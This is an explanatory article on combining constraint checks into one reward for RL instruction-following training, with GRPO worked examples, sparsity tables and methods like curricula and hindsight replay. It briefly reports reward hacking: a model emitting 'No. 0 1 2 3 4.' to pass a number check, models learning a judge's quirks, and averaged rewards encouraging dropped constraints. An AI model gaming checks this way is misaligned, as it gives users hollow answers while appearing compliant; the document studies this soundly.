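# Combining Many Constraint Checks into One Reward When Training Language Models to Follow Instructions

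## How constraint checks become a training reward

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a user asks, in the form the user asks for. Developers improve it partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a program or another model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Such algorithms usually need one number per response, but real instructions tend to contain several requirements, and a response can meet some and miss the rest. Developers therefore have to choose how to combine the results of several checks into one number, and the choice affects what the model learns.

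Consider an instruction for a customer-service assistant:

> Reply to a customer whose parcel arrived damaged. Use exactly three bullet points, stay under 80 words, include the refund date "14 March", keep a formal tone, and do not blame the courier.

The first sentence is the request. The second contains five constraints, which are requirements that a developer can check separately.

### Hard and soft constraints

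A short script can check three of the five constraints by counting the bullets, counting the words and searching the text for "14 March". A script like this can't tell whether a sentence is formal or subtly shifts the blame to the courier, so developers use a second language model, the judge, to check those two constraints. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a verification method for this sort of training, calls requirements that simple code can check hard constraints and those that need a judgement about meaning soft constraints. "Hard" here doesn't mean difficult. Some pipelines also use a model to sort constraints into the two kinds. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) includes a prompt for this, with "exactly 100 words" as an example of a hard constraint and "specify emotional tone" as a soft one.

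The standard catalogue of hard constraints comes from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2023). Its benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts built from 25 types of constraint, including word limits, required keywords, a fixed number of bullet points, and a set phrase at the end. Even these checks can reject a correct response. If an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, a plain string comparison fails it. IFEval therefore also has a loose version of each check, which strips formatting marks and the first or last line in various combinations and accepts the response if any resulting version passes. The loose check can wrongly accept a response, since deleting the first line can bring an overlong response under its word limit.

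Peng and colleagues measured how much the kind of check matters by having checkers pick which of two responses followed the instruction better. When the worse response broke only hard constraints, code picked correctly in 60.6% of cases and the judge model QwQ-32B in 31.5%. When it broke only soft constraints, code was correct in 13.2% of cases and the judge in 48.1%. Random guessing would score 50%, so ties presumably counted as errors. Using code for hard constraints and the judge for soft ones gave 58.1% overall, better than either alone.

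Each check returns 1 if the response satisfies its constraint and 0 if it does not. For the parcel instruction, the checks produce a list of five digits, called a vector. A reply that meets every constraint except the word limit gets (1, 0, 1, 1, 1). Some systems use finer values for soft constraints. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) uses a trained model to estimate the probability that a response satisfies a soft constraint, but still scores hard constraints as 0 or 1.

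None of the five check results measures how well the reply answers the customer. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case. When DeepSeek V4 Pro received a request alone, three judge models rated its answer 9.33 out of 10. When the request also required the response to include exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4." The check returned a 1, but the judges' rating fell to 2.00.

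### From five verdicts to one number

An aggregation function takes the vector and returns a single number, the reward. Write c₁, c₂, …, cₙ for the verdicts on the n constraints of an instruction. The all-or-nothing reward is their product:

R = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

One zero anywhere makes the product zero, so the reward is 1 if the response satisfies every constraint and 0 otherwise. The averaged reward, also known as partial credit, is the fraction satisfied:

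R = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

The reply that overruns its word limit earns 0 from the first formula and 0.8 from the second.

Both the averaged reward and the strict all-or-nothing rule are in use. Yoon and colleagues describe the averaged reward as the one that reinforcement learning on verifiable instructions optimises, and they train with it on 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. *MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula on 3,000 prompts with one to six constraints each. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the strict rule to evaluation. Human experts break each prompt into separately checkable criteria, averaging 7.44 for the complex single-turn prompts, and a response counts as correct only if a judge model finds that it satisfies all of them.

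When a paper describes its reward as an average, the average may not be over individual constraints. In *VerIF*, Peng and colleagues define an aggregation function F that can be an average or a product, and they use an average in their training runs. But by their formal definition, F takes only two binary inputs, one for whether the response satisfies all the hard constraints and one for whether it satisfies all the soft ones. The reward can therefore only be 0, 0.5 or 1, even though their training instructions have 6.2 constraints on average. This may be why Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, cite *VerIF* as an example of the all-or-nothing reward.

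### The same formulas as metrics

Both formulas were first used to evaluate models. Averaging the all-or-nothing score over a test set gives instruction-level accuracy, the share of instructions on which the model satisfies every constraint. Averaging the fraction of constraints satisfied gives constraint-level accuracy. Each reward is one of these metrics, computed for a single response and used as a training target. Zhang and colleagues define the metrics, then discuss what happens when each is used as the reward.

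Papers use conflicting terms for accuracy on whole prompts and on single constraints. In IFEval, "prompt-level accuracy" counts a prompt as correct only if the response satisfies every constraint in it. "Instruction-level accuracy" counts each constraint separately, because Zhou and colleagues call each constraint an instruction. *Jais 2* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, still follows this usage, while *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) and *MDP-GRPO* use other names for the same two quantities.

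| Work | Every constraint satisfied | Share of constraints satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | prompt-level accuracy | instruction-level accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues | instruction-level accuracy | constraint-level accuracy |
| *Rubrics to Tokens* | all-or-nothing | constraint satisfaction rate |
| Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues | hard success rate | soft success rate |

In the last row, "hard" and "soft" describe how strictly constraints are counted, not the type of constraint. The IFEval entry in the right-hand column is calculated slightly differently. Zhou and colleagues pool all constraints in the test set and take the percentage satisfied, so prompts with more constraints weigh more. If a model satisfies the only constraint of one prompt and two of the five constraints of another, the mean of the two shares is 0.7, while the pooled figure is three out of six, or 0.5.

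The gap between the strict and the lenient metric can be large. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 satisfied every constraint in 76.89% of prompts and 83.57% of constraints overall. For the weaker PaLM 2 S, the figures were 43.07% and 55.76%. Which metric matters more depends on the use. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues argue that a single violation often makes a response unusable, and point to legal templates and machine-readable output. That seems right for a file that another program has to read. A customer reply that runs over its limit to 85 words is still usable, although one that omits the refund date may not be.

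### What GRPO does with the reward

Many papers on this subject, including *VerIF* and *MDP-GRPO*, use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to update the model based on its reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for training on mathematics problems. GRPO compares a model's responses with one another, so it does not need a second network to estimate the expected reward.

For each instruction, the current model writes a group of responses. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 per question; Peng and colleagues took 16 per instruction, and Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues mostly 8. The reward function scores every response in the group. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread:

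Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, and Aᵢ is its advantage. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the change is larger the further the advantage is from zero. A clipping rule limits the effect of any one step, and a penalty helps keep the model close to a reference copy.

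The advantage is relative to the group, so a reward of 0.8 produces a positive advantage in a weak group and a negative one in a strong group. GRPO also assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response. If a reply is courteous in its first sentence and rude in its second, training reinforces both sentences or discourages both.

In a zero-variance group, all responses earn the same reward, so subtracting the mean leaves zero for each of them. The standard deviation is also zero, and GRPO by convention sets the advantages to zero to avoid dividing by it. *ExTra* (2026) includes a short proof that the reward-driven part of the update then vanishes, leaving only the penalty for drift. This happens whether the shared reward is high or low.

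Groups with no variance in reward are common. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, used recorded success rates on about 215,000 mathematics problems to calculate that 44% of groups would have no variance at the usual size of eight. Because those answers were graded right or wrong, the figure does not carry over to constraint lists in general, but an all-or-nothing reward is also binary. The averaged reward produces zero-variance groups too. If four replies to the parcel customer each miss a different constraint, all four earn 0.8 and the model learns nothing from comparing them, although their vectors differ.

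### Four responses to one instruction

Suppose the model writes four replies to the parcel customer. Response A satisfies all five constraints. Response B breaks only the length limit, at 95 words. Response C keeps to the length limit but is chatty. Response D has the three bullets and is short enough, but it is chatty, omits the refund date and blames the courier. The verdicts below follow the order of the constraints in the instruction: bullets, length, date, tone, blame.

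| Response | Verdicts | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage | Averaged reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.73 | 1.0 | 1.15 |
| B | 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.8 | 0.23 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.8 | 0.23 |
| D | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.4 | −1.61 |

The all-or-nothing rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. A's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, or 1.73, and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. The averaged rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.218, and B's reward of 0.8 is slightly above that mean.

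These figures come from dividing the summed squared deviations by the group size, as Bay and Yearick do. Others divide by the group size minus one, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) evidently do in the worked example in *GDPO*, a paper on training with several rewards at once. The advantages would then be 1.5 and −0.5 in the all-or-nothing case, and 0.99, 0.20, 0.20 and −1.39 in the averaged one, with the same signs and order as before.

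Averaging reinforces B and C although each breaks a constraint. It reinforces every token in B, including the fifteen or so excess words, so over many updates a model could learn to ignore the word limit. The all-or-nothing reward avoids this but treats B and C exactly like D, so a reply that needed a little trimming gets the same advantage of −0.58 as one that broke three constraints. The all-or-nothing reward also gives A the largest advantage in absolute terms, so the update mostly promotes the perfect reply, whereas averaging gives D the largest and mostly suppresses the worst one. Neither reward distinguishes B from C, although they break different constraints.

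B and C have a positive advantage only because D is in the group. If D also missed just one constraint, the averaged rewards would be 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. The advantages would then be 1.73 for A and −0.58 for the rest, the same as with the all-or-nothing reward. Partial credit therefore gives a flawed reply a positive advantage only when the group also contains a worse one, which is more likely early in training than late.

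If D stays and A is replaced with a reply that misses one constraint, the averaged rewards are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. The advantages are 0.58 for the three better replies and −1.73 for D, so the model still learns to avoid D. Under the all-or-nothing reward, all four replies earn 0, so the group has no variance. This happens more often as the list of constraints grows, because fewer groups contain a reply that, like A, meets every constraint.

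## All-or-nothing rewards and the missing signal on long lists

An all-or-nothing reward suits instructions where a response that fails even one constraint is useless, such as a request for machine-readable output. It also trains the model directly on instruction-level accuracy, the metric Zhang and colleagues use for all their instruction-following results.

The strict reward also increases most when the model improves on the constraint it satisfies least often. Suppose a model satisfies each constraint i with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. Its expected reward is then p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, so the gain from raising one probability is proportional to the product of the rest. If the model meets four constraints 90% of the time and a fifth 30% of the time, raising the fifth probability by one percentage point adds about 0.66 points to the rate of full success (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), while raising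 one of the others by the same amount adds only about 0.22. Either improvement adds 0.2 points to the averaged reward.

The drawback is that, by the same formula, meeting one constraint is rewarded only if the model also meets all the others. If one of the five probabilities is zero, improving the other four does not raise the expected reward.

### How quickly full successes run out

Suppose a model satisfies each constraint 80% of the time, independently of the others. It satisfies all n constraints with probability 0.8ⁿ, and a group of G responses contains no full success with probability (1 − 0.8ⁿ)ᴳ. Such a group gives GRPO no learning signal because every response receives the same reward.

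| Constraints | Full success per response | No success in 8 responses | No success in 16 | No success in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 4% | 0.2% | almost never |
| 10 | 11% | 40% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 91% | 83% | 48% |

Sampling more responses solves the problem at ten constraints but not at twenty, where 64 responses per instruction still leave almost half the groups without a success. Getting that share below 5% would take about 260 responses. At twenty constraints, very few groups of eight contain a success, but those that do are informative, since GRPO gives a lone success an advantage of 2.65 and each failure −0.38.

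All-or-nothing rewards are much less sparse for a better model. One that meets each constraint 95% of the time satisfies all twenty in 36% of responses, and only 3% of its groups of eight have no success. *Rubrics to Tokens* describes reward sparsity as a problem of the initial model, which must produce successful responses before it can learn from them. But a model at 80% needs some other source of learning to reach 95%.

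Measured success rates can fall even faster than the table suggests. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) attached between one and ten compatible constraints to each of 216 task descriptions from IFEval, so that only the length of the list varied. In one comparison, responses satisfied every constraint in 57.4% of prompts with five constraints but in only 21.3% of prompts with a longer list. If constraints were independent and each kept the same pass rate, going from five to ten, the benchmark's maximum, would reduce the success rate only to 33% (0.574 squared). Individual constraints probably also become harder to meet in longer lists, and Harada and colleagues did find that constraint-level accuracy declined across the models they tested.

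Code performed those checks. When GPT-4o did the grading, the two figures were 81.5% and 65.7%, so a judge that passes bad responses can make an all-or-nothing reward look much less sparse than it should.

Before training, developers can estimate how often a model will satisfy every constraint on a long list. Harada and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to results on up to nine constraints and predicted the rate of full success on ten with a mean absolute error of 0.03. About 500 samples were enough for a usable estimate.

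### When constraints fail together

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that constraints are met independently. If a model meets each of ten constraints 80% of the time, it could meet all ten anywhere from 0 to 80% of the time. The rate is 80% if the same responses fail every constraint, and 0 if the failures are spread out so that every response misses at least one. With real instructions, the rate can be higher or lower than it would be under independence. A response that overlooks the formatting part of a prompt may break several constraints at once, which concentrates failures in fewer responses and raises the rate. Meeting a tight word limit makes a response less likely to include a long list of required keywords, which lowers the rate.

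*Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark game in which teams consult a manual to decide which wires to cut, gives an idea of how much positive correlation can matter. Teams succeeded 79% of the time when they had to make one cut. If five cuts were independent, teams would get all five right 31% of the time, but they did so 52% of the time, because a team that had worked out how to communicate for the first cut could reuse the method. Constraints on a piece of text don't build on one another in quite this way, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

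For GRPO, it also matters whether the chance of meeting a constraint varies between responses or between instructions. Suppose half of all attempts at ten-constraint instructions are careful, meeting each constraint with probability 0.95, and half are careless, at 0.65. The average is still 0.8, but the rate of full success rises from 11% to 31%. If each response to each instruction is equally likely to be careful or careless, only 5% of groups of eight contain no full success. If instead half of the instructions are easy, with every attempt at 0.95, and half are hard, with every attempt at 0.65, then 45% of groups contain none. That is slightly worse than the 40% under independence, even though full successes are almost three times as common, because nearly all of them fall in the groups for easy instructions, which usually contain several.

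Larger groups don't help much in the second case. With 64 responses per instruction, 21% of groups would still have no success, compared with under 0.1% if all instructions were equally difficult. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) documents the same effect for repeated attempts at mathematics problems and at jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails drops exponentially with more attempts. The average of that chance over all problems can fall much more slowly, following a power law, because a few very hard problems account for most of the remaining failures. A developer choosing a group size therefore needs to consider the spread of success rates across prompts as well as the mean.

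### Filtering and short lists

The simplest remedy is to avoid long lists. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, in eight stages. The instruction-following stage uses GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward. Its data is about 14,000 single-turn prompts with two to six constraints each, all of which Python can check, and about 13,000 multi-turn conversations with an average of 2.7 constraints on the final reply, some of which need a judge.

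Two filters remove prompts from the set. The first removes a prompt if the model being trained passes it in more than 80% of eight trial responses, since groups for such prompts would often be all successes. The second removes a prompt if the teacher, the larger model Qwen3-235B-A22B, fails it in all four attempts, which suggests that the constraints conflict or that a check is faulty. Neither filter removes prompts that the teacher can solve but the trained model can't, so some groups without a success could remain. The team also left out optional criteria. Otherwise, an all-or-nothing reward could give zero to an acceptable response.

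With sixteen responses per prompt, sparsity looks like a minor problem for lists as short as these. If each of six constraints had an 80% pass rate, 26% of responses would satisfy all six, and fewer than 1% of groups would contain no such response. The model probably passed many constraints more than 80% of the time, since it already satisfied every constraint in 90.5% of IFEval prompts when the stage began.

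After 90 training steps, the IFEval score had risen to 94.5%. The score rose from 63.8% to 77.8% on IFBench, which tests 58 types of constraint chosen to differ from those usually used in training. It also rose from 45.5% to 62.9% on AdvancedIF and from 31.1% to 55.8% on Multi-challenge, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations. The training reward was still rising when the run ended. The AdvancedIF result is the most interesting for long lists because the benchmark's complex single-turn prompts average more than seven criteria, more than any single-turn list in training. But AdvancedIF also covers multi-turn conversations and system prompts, which the second dataset targets directly, so we can't tell from the overall gain how well training on short lists transfers to longer ones.

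These are before-and-after scores from a single recipe. Chang and colleagues did not run the stage with an averaged reward on the same prompts, so the results show that an all-or-nothing reward can work well on short, filtered lists, but not whether partial credit would have worked better or worse. The new data, the filters and the strong starting model also contributed to the gains.

Chang and colleagues report that the instruction-following stage produced larger gains, especially on AdvancedIF, when it started from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning on reasoning than when it started directly from the fine-tuned model. They think that complex instructions require the model to reason about the constraints before it answers. A model that does this would also satisfy every constraint more often and so have more full successes to learn from. The order of training stages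 may therefore itself reduce reward sparsity.

A related technique filters groups during training instead of filtering prompts beforehand. In the reasoning stage of the same recipe, the team sampled four times as many prompts as it needed and kept only groups whose mean reward was above 0 and no higher than 0.8. As the model improved, prompts that had produced no successes began to produce some and entered the training set automatically. The same approach would work for lists of constraints, but it requires a lot of generation when successes are rare. With 91% of groups lacking a success, a developer would have to generate about eleven groups for each one the model could learn from.

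### Adding constraints gradually

A curriculum makes the early training prompts easier instead of discarding the hard ones. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) started with about 3,000 seed instructions and added up to five constraints to each. They then split every complex instruction into versions with the first constraint, the first two, and so on up to the full list. This produced 2,806 prompts with one constraint, 2,619 with five, and similar numbers with two, three and four.

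A curriculum like this could help a weak model considerably under an all-or-nothing reward. If the model meets each constraint half the time, 78% of groups of eight responses contain no success with five constraints, 34% with three, and 0.4% with one. The model could learn from the short versions first and be more likely to succeed on the long ones when it reaches them.

But Ren and colleagues did not test this, because their reward averages the scores for individual constraints. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, with the curriculum and then again on the multi-constraint instructions alone. The scores for CFBench and FollowBench, like those for IFEval, count only responses that satisfy every constraint.

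| Benchmark | Before training | Trained without curriculum | Trained with curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 61.7 | 67.7 | 71.7 |
| CFBench | 36.0 | 40.0 | 42.0 |
| FollowBench | 41.7 | 45.5 | 49.1 |
| ComplexBench | 55.2 | 57.7 | 60.7 |
| Collie | 25.2 | 25.1 | 27.0 |

The curriculum accounts for 4 of the 10 points gained on IFEval and about half of the gain on FollowBench. Some of this gain may come from having more data, because splitting the instructions turns 2,619 full-length prompts into 13,570 prompts of all lengths. *Instructions are all you need*, a later paper from the same group, reports the same drops from removing the curriculum, so it doesn't add an independent test.

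Ren and colleagues say the curriculum helps because the model receives sparser rewards without it. This sparsity must differ from the kind in the table above, because their reward is an average, so a response that meets four of five constraints still earns 0.8. If the pass rate for each constraint stayed constant, the expected average would be the same for a list of any length. The lower rewards more likely arise because models meet a smaller share of the constraints when there are more of them, as Harada and colleagues measured.

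A second ablation suggests that finer rewards help even when every group has enough successful responses. For soft constraints, Ren and colleagues normally use the estimated probability that a response complies as the reward. When they rounded this probability to 0 or 1, the IFEval score fell from 71.7 to 69.9 and the FollowBench score from 49.1 to 47.1. These differences are small, but rounding is also a milder change than collapsing the whole list into a single 0 or 1.

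*SEIF* (2026) replaces the fixed levels with a second model, the Instructor, that writes the constraints. The Instructor's reward is one minus the share of its constraints that the model in training, the Follower, satisfies, or zero if the instructions are contradictory. Because the latest version of the Follower answers the instructions, the Instructor has to find harder constraints as the Follower improves. The Follower's own reward is again the share of constraints it satisfies. An all-or-nothing version would need a different reward for the Instructor, because an Instructor rewarded for the Follower's failures would soon write lists that the Follower never fully satisfies.

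### Replaying failures under shorter instructions

Zhang and colleagues keep the all-or-nothing reward and long lists, but change the instruction after the model has answered. Their method, Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR), borrows an idea from robotics and game-playing research. When an agent misses its goal, training can treat the attempt as a success at reaching the place where it ended up. HiR does the equivalent for language models by changing the instruction to contain only the constraints the response satisfied.

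For each instruction, the method works as follows:

1. The model writes six responses, and each earns an all-or-nothing reward.
2. The algorithm picks two of the failed responses. If fewer than two failed, it generates extra samples to make up the number.
3. For each of the two, it deletes the unmet constraints from the instruction. The response satisfies everything that remains, so it earns 1.
4. The model trains on the six original pairs and the two replayed ones.

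In the parcel example, Response B met every constraint except the 80-word limit. HiR would replay it under an instruction that drops the limit but keeps the other constraints (three bullets, the refund date, a formal tone and no blame). Response B would earn 1 under this shorter instruction and still earn 0 under the original. Zhang and colleagues show that the training objective then includes a preference between instructions as well as the usual preference between responses. Training makes the same text more likely after the shorter instruction and less likely after the full one. Because the two instructions differ only in the word limit, this contrast identifies the constraint that Response B missed, information that an ordinary all-or-nothing reward doesn't provide.

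The update also has to correct for the changed instruction. The model wrote Response B with the word limit in its prompt, so the algorithm divides each token's probability under the shortened instruction by its probability under the original instruction when the model generated it.

The choice of which failures to replay depends on a score:

F(y) = D(y) + λ × (share of constraints that y satisfies)

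D(y) is the entropy of the response, which measures how uncertain the model was about each token as it wrote. A high value indicates an unusual attempt that may teach the model something new. The formula sums entropy over all tokens without dividing by length, so longer responses tend to score higher. The weight λ starts at 2 and grows by 5% per training step, doubling about every fourteen steps. Training therefore favours varied responses at first and responses that nearly satisfy the full list later on. Zhang and colleagues found that a starting weight near 2 worked best for all three of their models, and performance fell clearly only when the weight was very small or very large.

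They trained on 16,969 instructions with at least five constraints each and about seven on average. Their control run used the same all-or-nothing reward and the same eight samples per instruction, without replay. A third run replayed randomly chosen failures. The table gives the mean instruction-level accuracy over their seven benchmarks, calculated from their individual benchmark scores.

| Model | Before training | All-or-nothing reward | With random replay | With HiR's selection |
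|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 41.8 | 50.7 | 53.2 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.5 | 57.5 | 60.9 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 61.2 | 65.9 | 68.0 | 69.0 |

HiR beat the plain all-or-nothing run on every benchmark for every model, by 3 to 4.5 points on average. It also beat a run with an averaged reward. Most of the benefit comes from replay itself, since random replay provides 58% to 76% of the gain over the control. HiR's selection rule beat random choice in 20 of 21 comparisons, but usually by only one or two points, so a developer who wanted a simpler system could replay at random and lose fairly little.

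Sparse rewards on lists of seven constraints seem to slow learning but not stop it. A model as weak as Llama-3.2-3B should produce many groups without a success on such lists, yet in the control run the plain all-or-nothing reward raised its average by 9 points. More than half of that gain came from one benchmark, MulDimIF, which shares its source with part of the training data and where accuracy rose from 35.8% to 76.3%. The average gain on the other six benchmarks was under 4 points.

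DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the soft constraints in both training and testing, so a model could raise its test scores by learning the judge's quirks. This problem also affects the control runs, so it casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the differences between methods. However, a method that learns faster could also learn those quirks faster.

### Constraints the model never meets

HiR deletes the constraints that a response failed. If none of the sampled responses satisfies a constraint, no replayed instruction includes it, so the model never trains on a rewarded example with that constraint. Zhang and colleagues concede that replayed failures may not teach a model to satisfy the original instruction in full. They claim only that the model learns something about handling part of the list.

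The failed responses still provide a negative signal under the original instruction, but its usefulness probably depends on the constraint. A model that learns to avoid long replies when the prompt sets a word limit will write shorter ones, as the limit requires. But if each sentence must begin with the next letter of the alphabet, a response can fail in countless ways, and making a few of them less likely does little to help the model find a correct response.

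Replay helps more when the model rarely meets a constraint than when it never does. Suppose a list has ten constraints, nine of which the model meets 80% of the time and one 2% of the time. Only 0.3% of responses meet all ten, and 98% of groups of eight contain no success. If replay raises the nine easier constraints to 95%, the share of groups without a success falls to 90%, which still leaves very little to learn from. Replay helps more directly by rewarding responses that meet the rare constraint but break another. The plain all-or-nothing reward gives these responses 0, while replay can give them 1 under an instruction that keeps the rare constraint.

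HiR's selection score works against this later in training. The score counts all constraints equally, so a response that satisfies a rarely met constraint but misses two commonly met ones ranks below a response that misses only the rarely met one. As λ grows, the algorithm will increasingly select the second kind, and the replayed instructions will tend to omit the hardest constraint. Giving more weight to rarely met constraints would avoid this.

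The model can also learn a constraint from other instructions. It may never meet a 50-word limit on a legal summary but often meet one on a greeting, and replay keeps the limit for the greeting. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that training extends what a model can do. They gave Qwen3-4B several attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt worked. The model trained with HiR stayed ahead of the untrained model as the number of attempts grew. If training had only made existing successes more frequent, the untrained model should have caught up. But instruction-level accuracy doesn't distinguish between types of constraint, so the result can't show whether the newly solved prompts contained constraints the model had never satisfied before.

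A curriculum instead keeps the hard constraint and removes the others. If the model meets a constraint 2% of the time when it appears alone, it would succeed at least once in about 15% of groups of eight responses, compared with 2% of groups on the full list of ten constraints. Ren and colleagues' version isolates only the first constraint, because each level adds to the one before. A hard constraint in fifth place always appears with the four before it. Training on each constraint separately before combining them would fix that with little extra effort.

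If the model can't satisfy a constraint even when it's the only one in the prompt, neither method has a success to reinforce, and the model needs examples from elsewhere. Chang and colleagues credit supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good responses, with providing the first successes that sparse rewards then reinforce. The effect of fine-tuning can be uneven across benchmarks. In Zhang and colleagues' baseline, training Llama-3.2-3B on responses from GPT-5 raised its MulDimIF accuracy from 35.8% to 66.9%, but changed its scores on the other six benchmarks by between −1.2 and 3.3 points.

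## Averaged partial credit and dropped constraints

An averaged reward lets a model learn from partly correct responses, even before it produces a fully correct one. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, argues this in a 2026 post using an example with 30 criteria. A response that satisfies 28 earns clearly more than one that satisfies 15, and the model can learn from the difference. An all-or-nothing reward would give both responses 0.

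For the model that meets each of twenty constraints 80% of the time, 91% of groups of eight contain no complete success. With the averaged reward, a group is uninformative only if all eight responses satisfy the same number of constraints, which happens about once in 100,000 groups. A constraint that the model never meets also doesn't block learning on the others, because each constraint met adds 1/n to the reward.

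Complete successes are rare enough for this to matter. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, sampled responses from five open models, the largest with 405 billion parameters, on prompts with up to five constraints. Depending on the model, 6% to 26% of the responses met every constraint. Of those, 54% came from prompts with one constraint and only 2% from prompts with five.

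Surge AI also reports that when it trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on multi-step agent tasks involving software tools, only 16.8% of the tasks gave the model anything to learn from under a pass/fail reward, compared with 82.7% when each criterion earned its own reward. These are a vendor's own figures, and the post doesn't say how Surge measured them. Agent tasks also differ considerably from lists of writing constraints, and a learning signal is useful only if it moves the model toward the intended behavior.

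Surge trained Qwen3-4B to follow written instructions, using about 900 prompts with a median of 19 criteria each. The reward was the share of criteria satisfied, which rose from 57.9% to 73.4% on held-out prompts. This is weak evidence of full compliance, because a model could reach 73.4% while failing the same few criteria every time. The model also gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF, which is better evidence if Surge used the benchmark's usual strict scoring.

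Many other systems average too. *VISA*, a method for generating instructions about images, is a recent example: *VISA* (2026) defines the reward as the fraction of an instruction's constraints that the response follows. Pyatkin and colleagues, who built the IFBench test and the IFTrain set of training constraints, use a weighted sum:

R = v₁m₁w₁ + v₂m₂w₂ + … + vₙmₙwₙ

Here vᵢ is the result of check i, mᵢ is a multiplier, and wᵢ is a weight. The formula doesn't divide by the number of constraints, n, but with equal weights this makes no difference to GRPO. All responses in a group answer the same instruction, so dividing every reward by n also divides the group's standard deviation by n, and the advantages stay the same. The division matters only if developers add another reward on a fixed scale, such as a bonus for general quality.

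With this reward, Pyatkin and colleagues raised the share of IFEval prompts that an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model fully satisfies from 81.1% to 92.2%, and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. Training on lists of up to five or six constraints worked better than training on lists of up to three, even though the test prompts have at most three. If averaging made models drop constraints freely, longer training lists would probably have lowered the scores. But if a model learned to drop one constraint in six, a test with only one or two constraints per prompt might not reveal it.

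### RECAST: averaging over thirteen constraints

*RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the averaged reward to much longer lists of constraints. Its dataset has 29,939 instructions with an average of 13.4 constraints each, of which code checks 4.8 and a judge model checks 8.6.

The constraints came from existing responses. Small programs measured features such as a response's length or opening words and turned them into hard constraints. A language model proposed soft constraints to fit the response, such as constraints on its style, and a filter removed any that the response didn't satisfy. Another model then picked a coherent subset and worked it into the instruction. Each list therefore has at least one known response that satisfies every constraint in it, barring filtering errors.

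Guo and colleagues fine-tuned two base models on this dataset and then ran 200 steps of GRPO, with 16 responses per instruction. Their test includes each task with 5, 10 and 15 constraints and then with the full list, and each level keeps all the constraints from the previous level. The table gives the percentage of test instructions on which the model satisfied every constraint.

| Constraints | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Llama-3.1-8B, after GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Qwen2.5-7B, after GRPO |
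|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 14.5 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 12.5 |
| 15 | 4.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| All | 4.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 7.0 |

Reinforcement learning improved five of the eight results and worsened three. Full success, averaged over the four levels, rose by 1.75 points for Llama and 0.5 points for Qwen. The scores move in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 instructions per level, so a two-point change is only about four instructions.

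Guo and colleagues describe the gains as consistent, but they base this on an overall average that mixes full success with two easier measures, success on the hard constraints alone and success on the soft ones alone. The FollowBench results are more convincing. Full satisfaction rose from 57.1% to 61.8% for Llama and from 59.6% to 63.2% for Qwen. These comparisons are with fine-tuning alone, so they don't show whether an all-or-nothing reward would have done better on the long lists.

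A small gain in full success could mean that the model improved on some constraints and neglected others, or that it improved slightly on all of them. For example, with fifteen independent constraints, raising each pass rate from 80% to 82% raises full success only from 3.5% to 5.1%.

### Why averaging might lead to dropping

Constraint dropping means giving up one constraint because the others bring more reward. Averaging makes this possible, but averaging alone doesn't mean that dropping a constraint will raise the total reward.

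If the model could learn to meet every constraint every time, the two rewards would have the same best policies. (A policy is a model's way of responding, including how often it gives each response.) A policy that always met every constraint would earn 1 under either reward, and any policy that sometimes missed one would earn less than 1 under both. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) states a corresponding result for reasoning problems, where partial credit goes to intermediate steps of a reference solution: if some policy reaches the goal almost surely, rewarding progress and rewarding only the outcome have the same optimal policies.

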